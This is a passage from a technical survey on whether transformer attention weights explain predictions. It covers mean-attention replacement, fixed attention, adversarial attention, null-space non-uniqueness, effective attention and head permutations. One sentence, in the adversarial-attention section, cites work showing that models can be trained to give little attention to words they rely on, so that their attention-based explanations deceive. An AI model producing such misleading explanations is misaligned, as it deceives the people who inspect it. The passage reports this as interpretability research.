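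These results show that attention weights in transformers affect predictions, but they leave open what the weights contribute. A shuffle removes both the match between weights and content and any regular pattern of position, such as a head attending to the previous token. It may do further damage by changing how much a head adds. After a shuffle, the large weight that a head had put on an attention sink moves to an ordinary token, and the head adds a long vector where it normally adds almost nothing.

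### Replacing each map with its average

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) removed only the part of each map that varies with the input. Their method, PAPA, runs a model on an unlabelled set of texts, records every head's map, and averages the maps entry by entry:

C^h = (1/|D|) Σ_e A_e^h

A_e^h is the attention map of head h on text e, and D is the set of texts. The head then uses C^h for every input. Its value vectors still come from the current text, so tokens still exchange information, but in fixed proportions.

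They applied this to base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have 144 heads in the base size and 384 in the large. The six tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding names, and labelling parts of speech. They froze each model instead of fine-tuning it, and trained a small classifier, or probe, on the vectors from all its layers.

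When every map was replaced, scores fell by an average of 8% relative to the original model. When half were replaced, scores almost never fell much, and some rose. To choose which half, Hassid and colleagues let each head use a mixture λA + (1 − λ)C, learned λ along with the probe, and replaced the maps in the heads with the smallest λ. This order worked better than random or layer-by-layer replacement, and starting with the largest λ worked worst.

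The models that originally scored best also lost the most performance. Hassid and colleagues take this as a hint that better models make more use of input-dependent attention. Six related models are too few to establish this, though later work on much larger models also suggests it.

The 8% figure is hard to interpret because the probe can do much of the task without any attention. Hassid and colleagues also set every attention map to zero, so the heads added nothing and the model processed each token alone. The table compares the results for RoBERTa-base. The last column is the gain of average maps over no attention, divided by the gain of the original maps over no attention. These ratios are approximate because the scores are rounded.

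| Task | Original maps | Average maps | All maps zero | Share of attention's benefit kept by average maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | all |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | about 90% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | about 65% |
| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | about 60% |
| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | about 40% |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | about 25% |

When average maps replace the originals, MNLI keeps only a quarter of the gain from attention. The raw score falls by just 12% because that gain was only 0.12. Finding names and parts of speech depends mostly on nearby words, which an average map can supply. MNLI requires comparing words across two sentences, and the positions of those words vary from input to input. In Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent models, performance also fell most on tasks that compare texts.

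### Why an average does less damage than a shuffle

An average map preserves whatever a head does consistently. In the small example, the first head's weights on a, b and c are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose this head usually attends to the token in a's position and its average weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average map then gives an output of (1.2, 0), close to the original (1.4, 0), whereas swapping the weights of a and b gave (0.6, 0).

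Real heads are often consistent in this way. Hassid and colleagues saw a diagonal pattern in about 90% of their average maps, with tokens mostly attending to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start of the input or the boundaries between texts. The researchers had moved those boundary tokens to fixed positions so that the patterns would line up across inputs, which contributed to the consistency. Average maps from MNLI worked about as well on the other tasks as maps from each task's own data, so the patterns seem to depend on the heads rather than the subject matter.

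The probe also accounts for some of the difference. Hassid and colleagues trained it on the altered model's vectors, so it could learn to use whatever information remained. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights without retraining the output layer, which had learned from normal vectors.

Performance fell further when the models had to fill in missing words, the task on which BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were originally trained. Replacing all the attention maps raised the base models' log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 2 by a further 1 to 1.5. The increase was only 0.44 for ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task. Hassid and colleagues infer that the other models did worse because they are too specialised in filling in words to adapt, rather than because the task itself requires more attention. The comparison supports this only weakly,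 because ELECTRA's log perplexity started at 3.51 and had less room to worsen.

The result matters most to someone reading a heat map when replacing a head's map with the average leaves the prediction unchanged. The average is the same for every text, so it can't give more weight to "dull" because of what the word means. An unchanged prediction therefore shows that the distinctive features of the head's map on that review weren't necessary for the prediction. The head itself may still have been essential, because it may have carried information from "dull" by drawing on the neighbouring word, as it always does.

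### Fixed patterns in decoder models

Hassid and colleagues tested encoders, which read a whole text at once. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) asked which heads can use fixed patterns in decoders, the GPT-style models that predict one token after another. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, paused training halfway, and measured how much each head's attention map varied across a sample of texts. They then replaced the maps of the least variable heads with fixed patterns fitted to their averages and resumed training.

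Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing 50% raised it by 2.5%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.0%. Fixing randomly chosen heads instead of low-variance ones nearly doubled the increase at 25%, even when the number of fixed heads in each layer was the same. The low-variance heads were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their weight widely, with 19% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for a matched group of other heads.

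Timing mattered even more. Fixing a quarter of the heads at any point between 25% and 60% of the way through training worsened performance by about 0.7%. Fixing them after training, when the other parameters could no longer adjust, worsened it by 8.2%. A faithfulness test needs to measure how far a finished model depends on its own varying attention maps, and only the 8.2% figure does so. The smaller figures measure how well a model can learn to perform without those maps.

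A head with a fixed attention pattern can still improve a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their models to recall which value went with which key in a list of 8 pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% to 29% for the model with ordinary attention and the models with heads removed. So a head may be important even if its attention map barely changes between inputs, though such a map is a poor guide to why one prediction differed from another.

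They also fixed heads in the publicly available language model Qwen3-4B, without further training. With 10% of the heads fixed, accuracy on five tasks changed by between −1.1 and +0.3 percentage points. Fixing more heads led to larger accuracy losses on average. The small effect at 10% is consistent with the 8.2% rise in the smaller model's perplexity, because benchmark accuracy is a coarser measure than perplexity, which depends on the prediction for every token.

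Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, followed models through training. For each pair of token types, such as "October" and "was", they measured the average attention a head gives one when updating the other. They used these averages to predict the head's contribution from the tokens present, ignoring their order. PAPA's averages instead keep position and discard token identity. Adler and colleagues then replaced every head's contribution with the prediction wherever the token was one of the 1,000 most common types, which make up about 65% of text.

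They did this at 19 points in the training of three Pythia language models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made predictions almost no worse, although the models were already improving quickly. The harm to predictions then rose sharply around the time that induction heads form, and kept rising until the end of training. After training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with the replacement in place all three performed similarly. The larger models' advantage therefore came from processing that depends on the particular context, which agrees with Hassid and colleagues' hint about stronger encoders.

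Adler and colleagues also replaced the values with averages, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights. Some of the drop in performance comes from losing what the surrounding text had added to each token's vector. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from small or weak models, where fixed attention maps do little harm, hold for the large models now in use.

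In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya kept the attention maps input-dependent, whereas all the experiments above make them less specific to their input. They shifted attention toward articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by adding a constant of up to 2 to their attention scores in all heads and layers. With a constant of 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B didn't improve significantly. OPT-1.3B's predictions improved when the relevant context was near and worsened slightly when it was further away. Llama-3.2-3B's predictions seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

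Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter because of the information their vectors have accumulated, not because of the attention they receive. Their evidence is too limited to support such a general claim. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. Shifting attention uniformly across all heads could also help in some heads and hurt in others, with little net effect.

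### Models trained with fixed maps from the start

Researchers have also trained decoders whose attention maps never depend on the input. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining test, these experiments show what a task requires rather than what an ordinary trained model uses. They still help explain why results differ so much between tasks.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, replaced attention with random mixing weights that were fixed before training and identical for every input. They compared this model, MixiT, with a standard transformer and with one whose query and key matrices, which are used to compare tokens, stayed at their random starting values. The attention weights in this last model still vary with the text.

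| Task | Standard | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Fixed mixing was enough to classify reviews, where the evidence is spread over the text and its exact location hardly matters. It failed at retrieval, where the model must find one item whose position changes every time. The model with random queries and keys nearly matched the standard one, so retrieval requires weights that respond to the input, but training the query and key matrices adds comparatively little. Testing attention only on sentiment classification will tend to make the weights look unnecessary.

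Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained decoders of about 500 million parameters and reported that versions with fixed attention maps kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks. Guessing scores about 40% on those tasks, so the percentage makes the fixed maps look better than they are. On Wikipedia text, one of these versions had a perplexity of about 300,000, far worse than the 993.5 of a model in which tokens couldn't exchange information. When Xue and colleagues simplified attention in only every other layer, performance often matched or exceeded that of the standard model, apparently because the remaining standard layers compensated for the simplified ones.

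### Adversarial attention in transformers

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, extended Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary to a transformer. In the frozen version, they kept a trained model's parameters and optimised its attention to differ as much as possible from the original. In the retrained version, they trained a new model with the same aim. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they measured the difference by JSD, which is at most 0.69.

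| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Frozen adversary: accuracy (JSD) | Retrained adversary: accuracy (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89% | 71% (0.62) | 87% (0.64) |
| SST | 79% | 76% (0.57) | 78% (0.57) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 91% | 87% (0.62) | 92% (0.62) |

With very different attention weights, the frozen model scored 18 points lower on IMDB but only 3 or 4 points lower on the other two datasets. The retrained model lost at most 2 points and did slightly better than normal on 20 Newsgroups. Meister and colleagues suggest that retraining lets the model move information to whichever positions receive weight, as the adversarial LSTMs had presumably done. Their gradient measurements make this plausible, because each position's vector in the ordinary transformer already depended on many of the input words.

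As with the earlier retraining tests, only results from tests that keep the model frozen are evidence about a given trained model. The retraining results are a reason not to trust a heat map without knowing how the model was trained. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that models can even be trained to give little attention to words they rely on.

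Meister and colleagues' transformer had two layers with one head each, so their experiment applies the adversarial test to self-attention but not to multiple heads. Their retrained model could keep its accuracy only by moving information between positions or around the attention layers, while a multi-head model could also move it from one head to another.

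## Can different attention weights produce exactly the same output?

Yes, if the text is long enough. For a head in BERT-base, 66 tokens are enough. Jain and Wallace's search allowed alternative weights that changed the prediction slightly. The alternatives in this section leave the layer's output identical, so every later vector, attention map and prediction is identical too.

Head 1 of the running example can produce the same output with different weights. Its weights on a, b and c are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its projected values are (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and its output is (1.4, 0). With weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the first entry is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, which is still 1.4, but the top token is now c instead of a. Softmax can't return an exact zero, but weights of 0.41, 0.01 and 0.58 also give 1.4. Because c's projected value is halfway between those of a and b, moving equal amounts of weight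 from a and b to c doesn't change the output.

### Counting a head's alternatives

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output in heads of real models. When a head updates a token, its output is aT, where a is the row of the head's n weights for that token and T is the matrix whose rows are its n projected values. If the weights change by δ, the output becomes (a + δ)T = aT + δT, so it stays the same exactly when δT = 0. The changes with this property form the null space of T.

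The size of the null space depends on the rank of T, the number of linearly independent rows it has. T is the product of the token vectors, the value matrix and the head's output matrix. The value matrix reduces each token's vector to d_v numbers (from 768 to 64 in BERT-base), and the output matrix expands them again. The expansion can't increase the rank, so T has rank at most d_v, however long the text. The null space has dimension n minus the rank of T, which is at least n − d_v.

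The weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of δ must sum to 0. Brunner and colleagues impose this constraint by adding a column of ones to T, which raises its rank by at most 1. At least n − d_v − 1 independent directions remain for δ, so alternative weights exist whenever n > d_v + 1.

Finally, no weight may fall below zero. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. The largest allowed step is the smallest a_j / |δ_j| among the weights that decrease.

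In the running example, d_v is 1 and n is 3, which leaves one free direction, (−1, −1, 2). The smallest ratio is 0.2, for b, and a step of that size gives the weights 0.4, 0 and 0.6. For a BERT-base head and a text of 128 tokens, the weights can vary in 127 directions, and at least 63 of these leave the output unchanged. For 512 tokens, at least 447 of 511 do. For 65 tokens or fewer, the weights are generally unique.

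This count doesn't show how far the weights can move. If head 1 had weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the longest step towards c would lead only to 0.97, 0 and 0.03, and a would still have the largest weight. Brunner and colleagues note that a head with all its weight on one token may have no other weights that give the same output. Such weights exist only if some weighted average of the other tokens' projected values equals that token's projected value. A head that attended only to c could switch to half a and half b, but a head that attended only to a couldn't change its weights without changing its output. Non-uniqueness is therefore a bigger problem for diffuse attention maps than for focused ones.

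### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row of weights that lies in the null space of T, since it doesn't affect the output. The remaining part, which is at right angles to the null space, produces the whole output, and they call it effective attention. For head 1 it is (0.56, 0, 0.28), since 0.56 × 2 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.4. All rows of weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. But effective attention isn't a set of attention weights, because its entries may not sum to 1 (here they sum to 0.84) and some can be negative.

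Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens it was identical to raw attention, and the correlation between the two fell as passages got longer. The raw weights in BERT's middle layers have a large peak on [SEP], the marker that BERT places after each text. In effective attention that peak disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. In one passage, the strongest remaining link away from the diagonal connected the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. They warned against drawing much from a single example.

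Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the idea more widely, with BERT-base fine-tuned on five tasks. They used an image classifier to sort the attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to marker tokens, appeared in 37% to 47% of raw maps on the four tasks with paired texts, but in only 9% to 17% of effective maps. On the single-sentence task, SST-2, the share fell only from 18% to 15%. In the last layer, effective attention gave less weight than raw attention to [SEP] and punctuation, and more to nouns, pronouns and verbs. The [CLS] marker at the start of the input kept its weight, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

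The size of the change on MRPC, one of the paired tasks, is puzzling. Brunner and colleagues report that its inputs average 58 tokens, and at that length the null space should usually be empty. Sun and Marasović may have padded short inputs to 128 tokens and counted the padding, which would enlarge the null space for reasons unrelated to the text.

The peak on [SEP] probably vanishes because the token's projected value is small. A token with a projected value of zero always has an effective weight of zero, as b does in head 1. Attention sinks in newer models seem to work similarly. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and adds almost nothing, that token's value must be close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes setting the first token's value to zero in heads that put more than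 75% of their attention on it, and concludes that the value carried no useful meaning there. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a small value isn't necessarily redundant, because rotating the heads' outputs towards the sink's value improved performance.

A token whose value is exactly zero still affects the output through its attention weight. In head 1, b adds nothing, but moving its weight of 0.2 to a would raise the output from 1.4 to 1.8. Effective attention hides this effect because it drops the requirement that weights sum to 1. The vanishing peak therefore shows that [SEP] contributes little content, but it doesn't show that the model would behave the same if its heads attended elsewhere.

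Effective attention is also an awkward measure of influence because it depends heavily on text length. In a 50-token text, [SEP] normally keeps its full weight in effective attention, even if its projected value is as small as in a 128-token text.

### Trade-offs between heads

The derivation above requires each head's output to stay the same. But later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so one head's output could change if another head's output offset the change.

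For one updated token, the n weights from each of the H heads form a row of Hn numbers, and the heads' stacked projected values form a matrix with Hn rows and rank r. Keeping the layer's output fixed imposes r independent conditions on the weights, and requiring each head's weights to sum to 1 adds at most H more. The weights can therefore vary in at least Hn − H − r independent directions without changing the output.

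If the heads write to separate parts of the output, r is the sum of their ranks and the formula adds up the directions available within each head. In the running example, head 1 writes only to the first coordinate and head 2 only to the second, so r is 2 and the count is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, one direction for each head. When the heads' outputs overlap, r is smaller than the sum of their ranks, and the additional directions are trade-offs in which changes to different heads' weights cancel in the output.

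Suppose that later layers read only the sum of the two coordinates, which is 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8. Now r is 1 and there are three free directions. The extra one allows combinations like this:

| | Head 1 weights (a, b, c) | Head 1 output | Head 2 weights (a, b, c) | Head 2 output | Sum read by later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Alternative | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

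Analysing either head alone wouldn't reveal this alternative, because each head's output changes. Effective attention computed head by head would differ between the two rows, even though the rest of the model computes exactly the same thing in both cases.

How much the heads overlap depends on the model. In BERT-base, the 12 heads have 64 dimensions each, which add up to the 768 dimensions of the layer's output. If the full output matrix is invertible, the heads' outputs are independent, so a change in one head's output cannot be exactly cancelled by changes in the others. For a text of 128 tokens, the formula gives 1,536 − 12 − 768 = 756 free directions, or 63 within each head. Heads must overlap in models where their combined dimensions exceed those of the layer's output.

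The number of conditions also falls if only the final prediction has to stay the same. A BERT classifier uses only the [CLS] vector from the last layer, so the weights that update other tokens in that layer have no effect on the prediction. The [CLS] token has 1,524 independent weights across the 12 heads. With two possible labels, holding the prediction fixed imposes one condition on these weights, which leaves about 1,523 directions in which they can change. Most of these directions involve changes in several heads at once.

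### Could the model have produced the alternative weights?

A model computes its attention weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step. A head's scores are dot products of vectors with d_k entries, so the n by n score matrix has rank at most d_k. The head can produce an alternative attention map only if some score matrix of rank at most d_k could generate it.

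They tested this with a one-layer transformer trained on IMDB reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights, then calculated the scores each set would need. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax output, so they chose the constants that made the rank as low as possible. Every alternative still needed scores of full rank, above the limit of 64 set by the size of the query and key vectors, so no vectors of that size could have produced any of them.

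This is a good reason to doubt randomly constructed alternatives, but it doesn't show that the original weights are unique. Random matrices nearly always have full rank, so a random search would miss suitable alternatives even if many existed. A rough count suggests that many do exist. For 128 tokens, the attention maps that rank-64 scores can produce vary in about 12,200 independent ways. Fixing the head's output at every position imposes 8,192 conditions (128 × 64), which leaves about 4,000 independent ways to vary the weights, half as many as there would be without the limit on rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues also accept that the weights can still be non-unique.

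The same count supports their claim that smaller keys make weights more identifiable. With keys of size 32, the maps vary in only about 7,100 ways, fewer than the number of conditions, so we would usually expect no nearby alternatives. The rank limit doesn't affect the running example because it has only one updated token, and so a single row of scores.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using either smaller keys or larger value vectors. In their design with larger values, each of the 8 heads has value vectors of 512 entries instead of 64, and the model adds the heads' outputs rather than joining them end to end. In a trained model of this kind, a head's weights were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Across ten text-classification datasets, neither remedy generally reduced accuracy. On IMDB, for example, the standard model scored 80.3% with keys of size 64 and 88.4% with keys of size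 1. The model with larger values scored 87.7% and 88.8% at those key sizes.

However, larger value vectors only ensure that each head's own output determines its weights. Different weights can still produce the same layer output, because changes in one head's output can cancel changes in another's. All 8 heads share the same 512 output dimensions, so r still can't exceed 512. For 128 tokens, the formula gives at least 8 × 128 − 8 − 512 = 504 free directions, the same as for the standard design.

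### Efficient attention

Effective attention can have negative entries, which are hard to interpret as shares. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention to solve this. It removes only the part of the weights that lies in the null space of T with the column of ones added. The remaining weights give the same output and always sum to 1. For head 1 with its usual weights, efficient attention is about (0.533, 0.133, 0.333), and the alternative weights (0.4, 0, 0.6) have the same efficient attention.

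Efficient attention can have negative entries, so it is not always a probability distribution, although Naim and Asher say they have proved the opposite. Suppose head 1 had weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The free direction is (1, 1, −2), and the part of the weights along it is 0.85/6 times that vector, or about (0.142, 0.142, −0.283). Subtracting it leaves about (0.758, −0.092, 0.333). These numbers sum to 1 and give the correct output of 1.85, but b has a negative weight.

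The mistake is in the induction. The claim is true for two tokens, because if any alternative exists, the projection gives each token exactly one half. The step from n tokens to n + 1 expresses the last entry in terms of the others and applies the n-token result to those others. But that result requires them to sum to 1, and in general they don't. In the counterexample, the first two entries sum to 0.667.

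One could repair the definition by choosing, among all valid weights that give the same output, the set with the smallest sum of squares. That set is always unique and contains no negative weights, and in the counterexample it is (0.85, 0, 0.15). But this rule would still be the analyst's choice. The model didn't compute those weights, and having the smallest sum of squares doesn't make them a better account of what the model did.

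Naim and Asher's experiments don't depend on the faulty step, but they test less than the paper suggests. They use the same kind of model as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, which is not a full transformer and does not have multiple heads. The experiments consist of three comparisons on four text-classification datasets.

One experiment replaced each model's attention with efficient attention and compared the predictions. The root-mean-square difference was 0.02 to 0.03, which the paper attributes to calculation error. In theory the difference should be zero, and 0.02 seems large for rounding alone.

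They also compared the efficient attention of the original models with that of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, and called the differences negligible. But by one of their measures, a weighted distance, the two sets of efficient weights differed by 0.15 on AG News and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups, while the predictions differed by 0.009 and 0.167. The theory does not imply that the efficient weights should agree, because an adversary has its own hidden states and therefore a different null space.

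Finally, Naim and Asher replaced every attention weight with 1 minus that weight and found that predictions changed. The original weights over n tokens sum to 1, so the new ones sum to n − 1. Unless they rescaled the new weights, the decoder received a far larger vector than any it received in training, so we can learn little about attention from the change in its predictions.

### Models that solve the same task with different maps

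The alternatives so far have all been different weights for the same model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much attention maps can differ between models that have learned the same task in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. Which closing bracket may come next depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A natural guess is that a model will attend to that bracket, and earlier research had found heads that seemed to do so.

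Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. They assumed that the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and found a condition on the second layer's attention that is necessary for perfect predictions and, in a suitable construction, sufficient. The condition is that the contributions of two matched brackets cancel, because a matched pair doesn't affect what comes next. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including one that gives every token the same weight. With uniform weights, the model can give each opening bracket a value vector and its partner the opposite vector, so that only unmatched brackets remain in the sum. The feed-forward part then identifies which of them came last. In this model, the attention map doesn't show which bracket determined the prediction, because only the value vectors distinguish the brackets.

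Training also produced varied attention maps. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points per design, and all predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. They measured the difference between two maps as the sum of squared differences between their weights. On a 16-bracket string, the average difference between models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. When they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, which left fewer ways to solve the task, the average fell to 0.24.

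This result shows that a model's attention map can't be inferred from its task, and that a sensible-looking pattern is weak evidence of how a model works. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of random seeds, it doesn't show that any one model's map misdescribes that model. Wen and colleagues also trained models to copy their input. Some had tidy attention patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets, that were useless for copying. These models could copy through the residual stream instead.

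### What non-uniqueness implies about the actual weights

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them. This matters to someone who has the output and wants to infer the weights. Researchers who have the model can directly read the weights it computes for a given input. Those weights aren't uncertain or wrong just because other weights would produce the same output.

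The alternative weights rule out some counterfactual claims. For example, it is false that head 1's output would have been different if c had received more weight than a, because some alternatives give c more weight than a without changing the output. Claims about a specific change can still be true, such as that swapping the weights of a and b lowers the output to 0.6. A random change almost never lies exactly in the null space, so it will have some effect, though perhaps a small one. Non-uniqueness is therefore compatible with the large losses that Vashishth and colleagues found when they shuffled BERT's attention weights.

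Whether alternative weights give the same output also depends on the input. If c's projected value in another text were (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), the original weights would give 1.2 and the alternative weights 0.8. A different set of heads would have to produce suitable alternative weights for every text to behave identically, and several recent proofs show that this is possible only in limited cases. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that heads with different query–key matrices can't cancel one another on all inputs unless each contributes nothing. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends results of this kind to models with rotary position encoding, which most current language models use. Under mild conditions, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same heads, apart from their order and changes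 to the matrices that cancel out.

Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that if two multi-head layers give the same output at the last token for every three-token input, they have the same heads, once heads with identical query–key matrices have been merged. They also give a method for recovering the heads from outputs alone. They feed the layer one altered token followed by m copies of another. As m grows, head h's weight on the altered token falls as r_h / (m + r_h), where r_h depends on that head's scores. The total output is a sum of such curves, and measuring it at enough values of m separates them. In the running example, the outputs for one text can't distinguish weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 from 0.4, 0, 0.6, but outputs for many texts could.

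The evidence for deep models is more limited. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that the function computed by a stack of single-head softmax layers almost always determines the scores in every layer. One exception is when a layer makes all the token vectors equal, because later scores then have no effect. But even when the scores are determined, those in deeper layers can have very little effect on the output. Near an all-zero input, changing the last layer's scores affects only terms of order 3 or higher in the input for a one-layer stack, and of order 55 or higher for a four-layer stack. The problem may be less severe in real transformers, because they have a residual stream that preserves differences between tokens, and Konda's stacks do not.

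These proofs make it harder to dismiss a model's weights as an arbitrary choice among equivalent alternatives, because the alternatives would generally have produced different outputs on other texts. But the weights still can't be read as a ranking of importance, because on the text being examined, c's weight can rise above a's without changing the model's output.

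## What does permuting heads preserve, and what does it change?

Permuting a layer's heads preserves its output if every head keeps its own query, key, value and output matrices. If the attention maps move to different heads while the projected values stay in place, the output usually changes. Both operations could be called permuting the heads, and neither changes the head-averaged map, so someone who looks only at averages can't tell them apart. A token shuffle, as in Jain and Wallace's test, moves weights between tokens within a head.

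The table shows these operations applied to the running example, along with doubling one head's projected values and splitting one head into two.

| Operation | Head 1 weights (a, b, c) | Head 2 weights (a, b, c) | Head-averaged weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (1.4, 1.4) |
| Head relabelling | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (1.4, 1.4) |
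| Map swap | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Token shuffle in head 1 (a and b exchanged) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (0.6, 1.4) |
| Doubling head 1's projected values | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (2.8, 1.4) |
| Splitting head 1 into two | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (twice) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.467, 0.333, 0.2 | (1.4, 1.4) |

Head relabelling and the map swap produce exactly the same attention maps under the same head numbers, but relabelling doesn't change the output, while the map swap reduces it by more than half.

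### Head relabelling

Permuting the heads in a layer does not change the layer's output, because the output is a sum over heads. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a permutation as giving each position in the layer the query, key, value and output matrices of some other position, which "only reorders the summands". A BERT-base layer has 12 heads, which can be ordered in about 479 million ways. All 12 layers together have about 10^104 possible orderings, and the resulting models all make the same predictions on every text.

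All four matrices have to move together. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, build this requirement into a program that finds which parts of a network can change places. They point out that an earlier method of representing networks as graphs didn't record which head each coordinate belonged to, so it allowed rearrangements that mix coordinates from different heads and change the function.

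### Map swaps and token shuffles

To see what a map swap does, let A₁ and A₂ be the two heads' maps, with one row for each updated token, and let V₁ and V₂ be the matrices whose rows are the heads' projected values. The two heads together add A₁V₁ + A₂V₂ before the swap and A₂V₁ + A₁V₂ after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change:

(A₂ − A₁)V₁ + (A₁ − A₂)V₂ = −(A₁ − A₂)(V₁ − V₂)

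In the running example, A₁ − A₂ is (0.4, −0.4, 0), and the rows of V₁ − V₂ are (2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −1). Their product is (0.8, 0.8), so the output falls by 0.8 in each coordinate.

The change is zero if the two maps are the same. It is also zero if the two heads' projected values differ by the same vector for every token (or not at all), because each row of A₁ − A₂ sums to zero and so cancels any constant. Otherwise, it is zero only if every row of A₁ − A₂ lies in the left null space of V₁ − V₂, which would be a coincidence in a trained model. The change can still be small, for instance when both heads put nearly all their weight on the same attention sink.

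Exchanging two heads' query and key matrices while leaving their value and output matrices in place swaps the heads' attention maps on every text. The layer still works, but it computes a different function.

Swapping maps between heads leaves the head-averaged map unchanged, and that averaged map describes a different layer, one in which every head uses the same weights. The output of that layer exactly equals the average of the outputs over every possible assignment of the original maps to the heads. In the running example, the two assignments give (1.4, 1.4) and (0.6, 0.6), whose average is (1, 1), and giving both heads the averaged weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 also produces (1, 1). The model's actual output depends on which map is paired with which projected values, and averaging discards that pairing.

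A token shuffle preserves less than a map swap. It keeps the list of weights within a head, and therefore how concentrated they are, but it usually changes both the head-averaged map and the output. In the running example, exchanging the weights of a and b in both heads has the same result as a map swap, but only because the two maps mirror each other.

Conversely, doubling head 1's projected values changes the output but leaves every attention map in the layer unchanged. So the maps don't determine what a layer adds to the residual stream, even when all of them are known and matched to the right heads.

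### Splitting one head into two

A model can also compute the same function with a different number of heads. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can be split into two heads with the same query and key matrices, one with a share α of the original's value–output product and the other with the remaining 1 − α. Both heads have the original's attention map, and their contributions add up to the original's.

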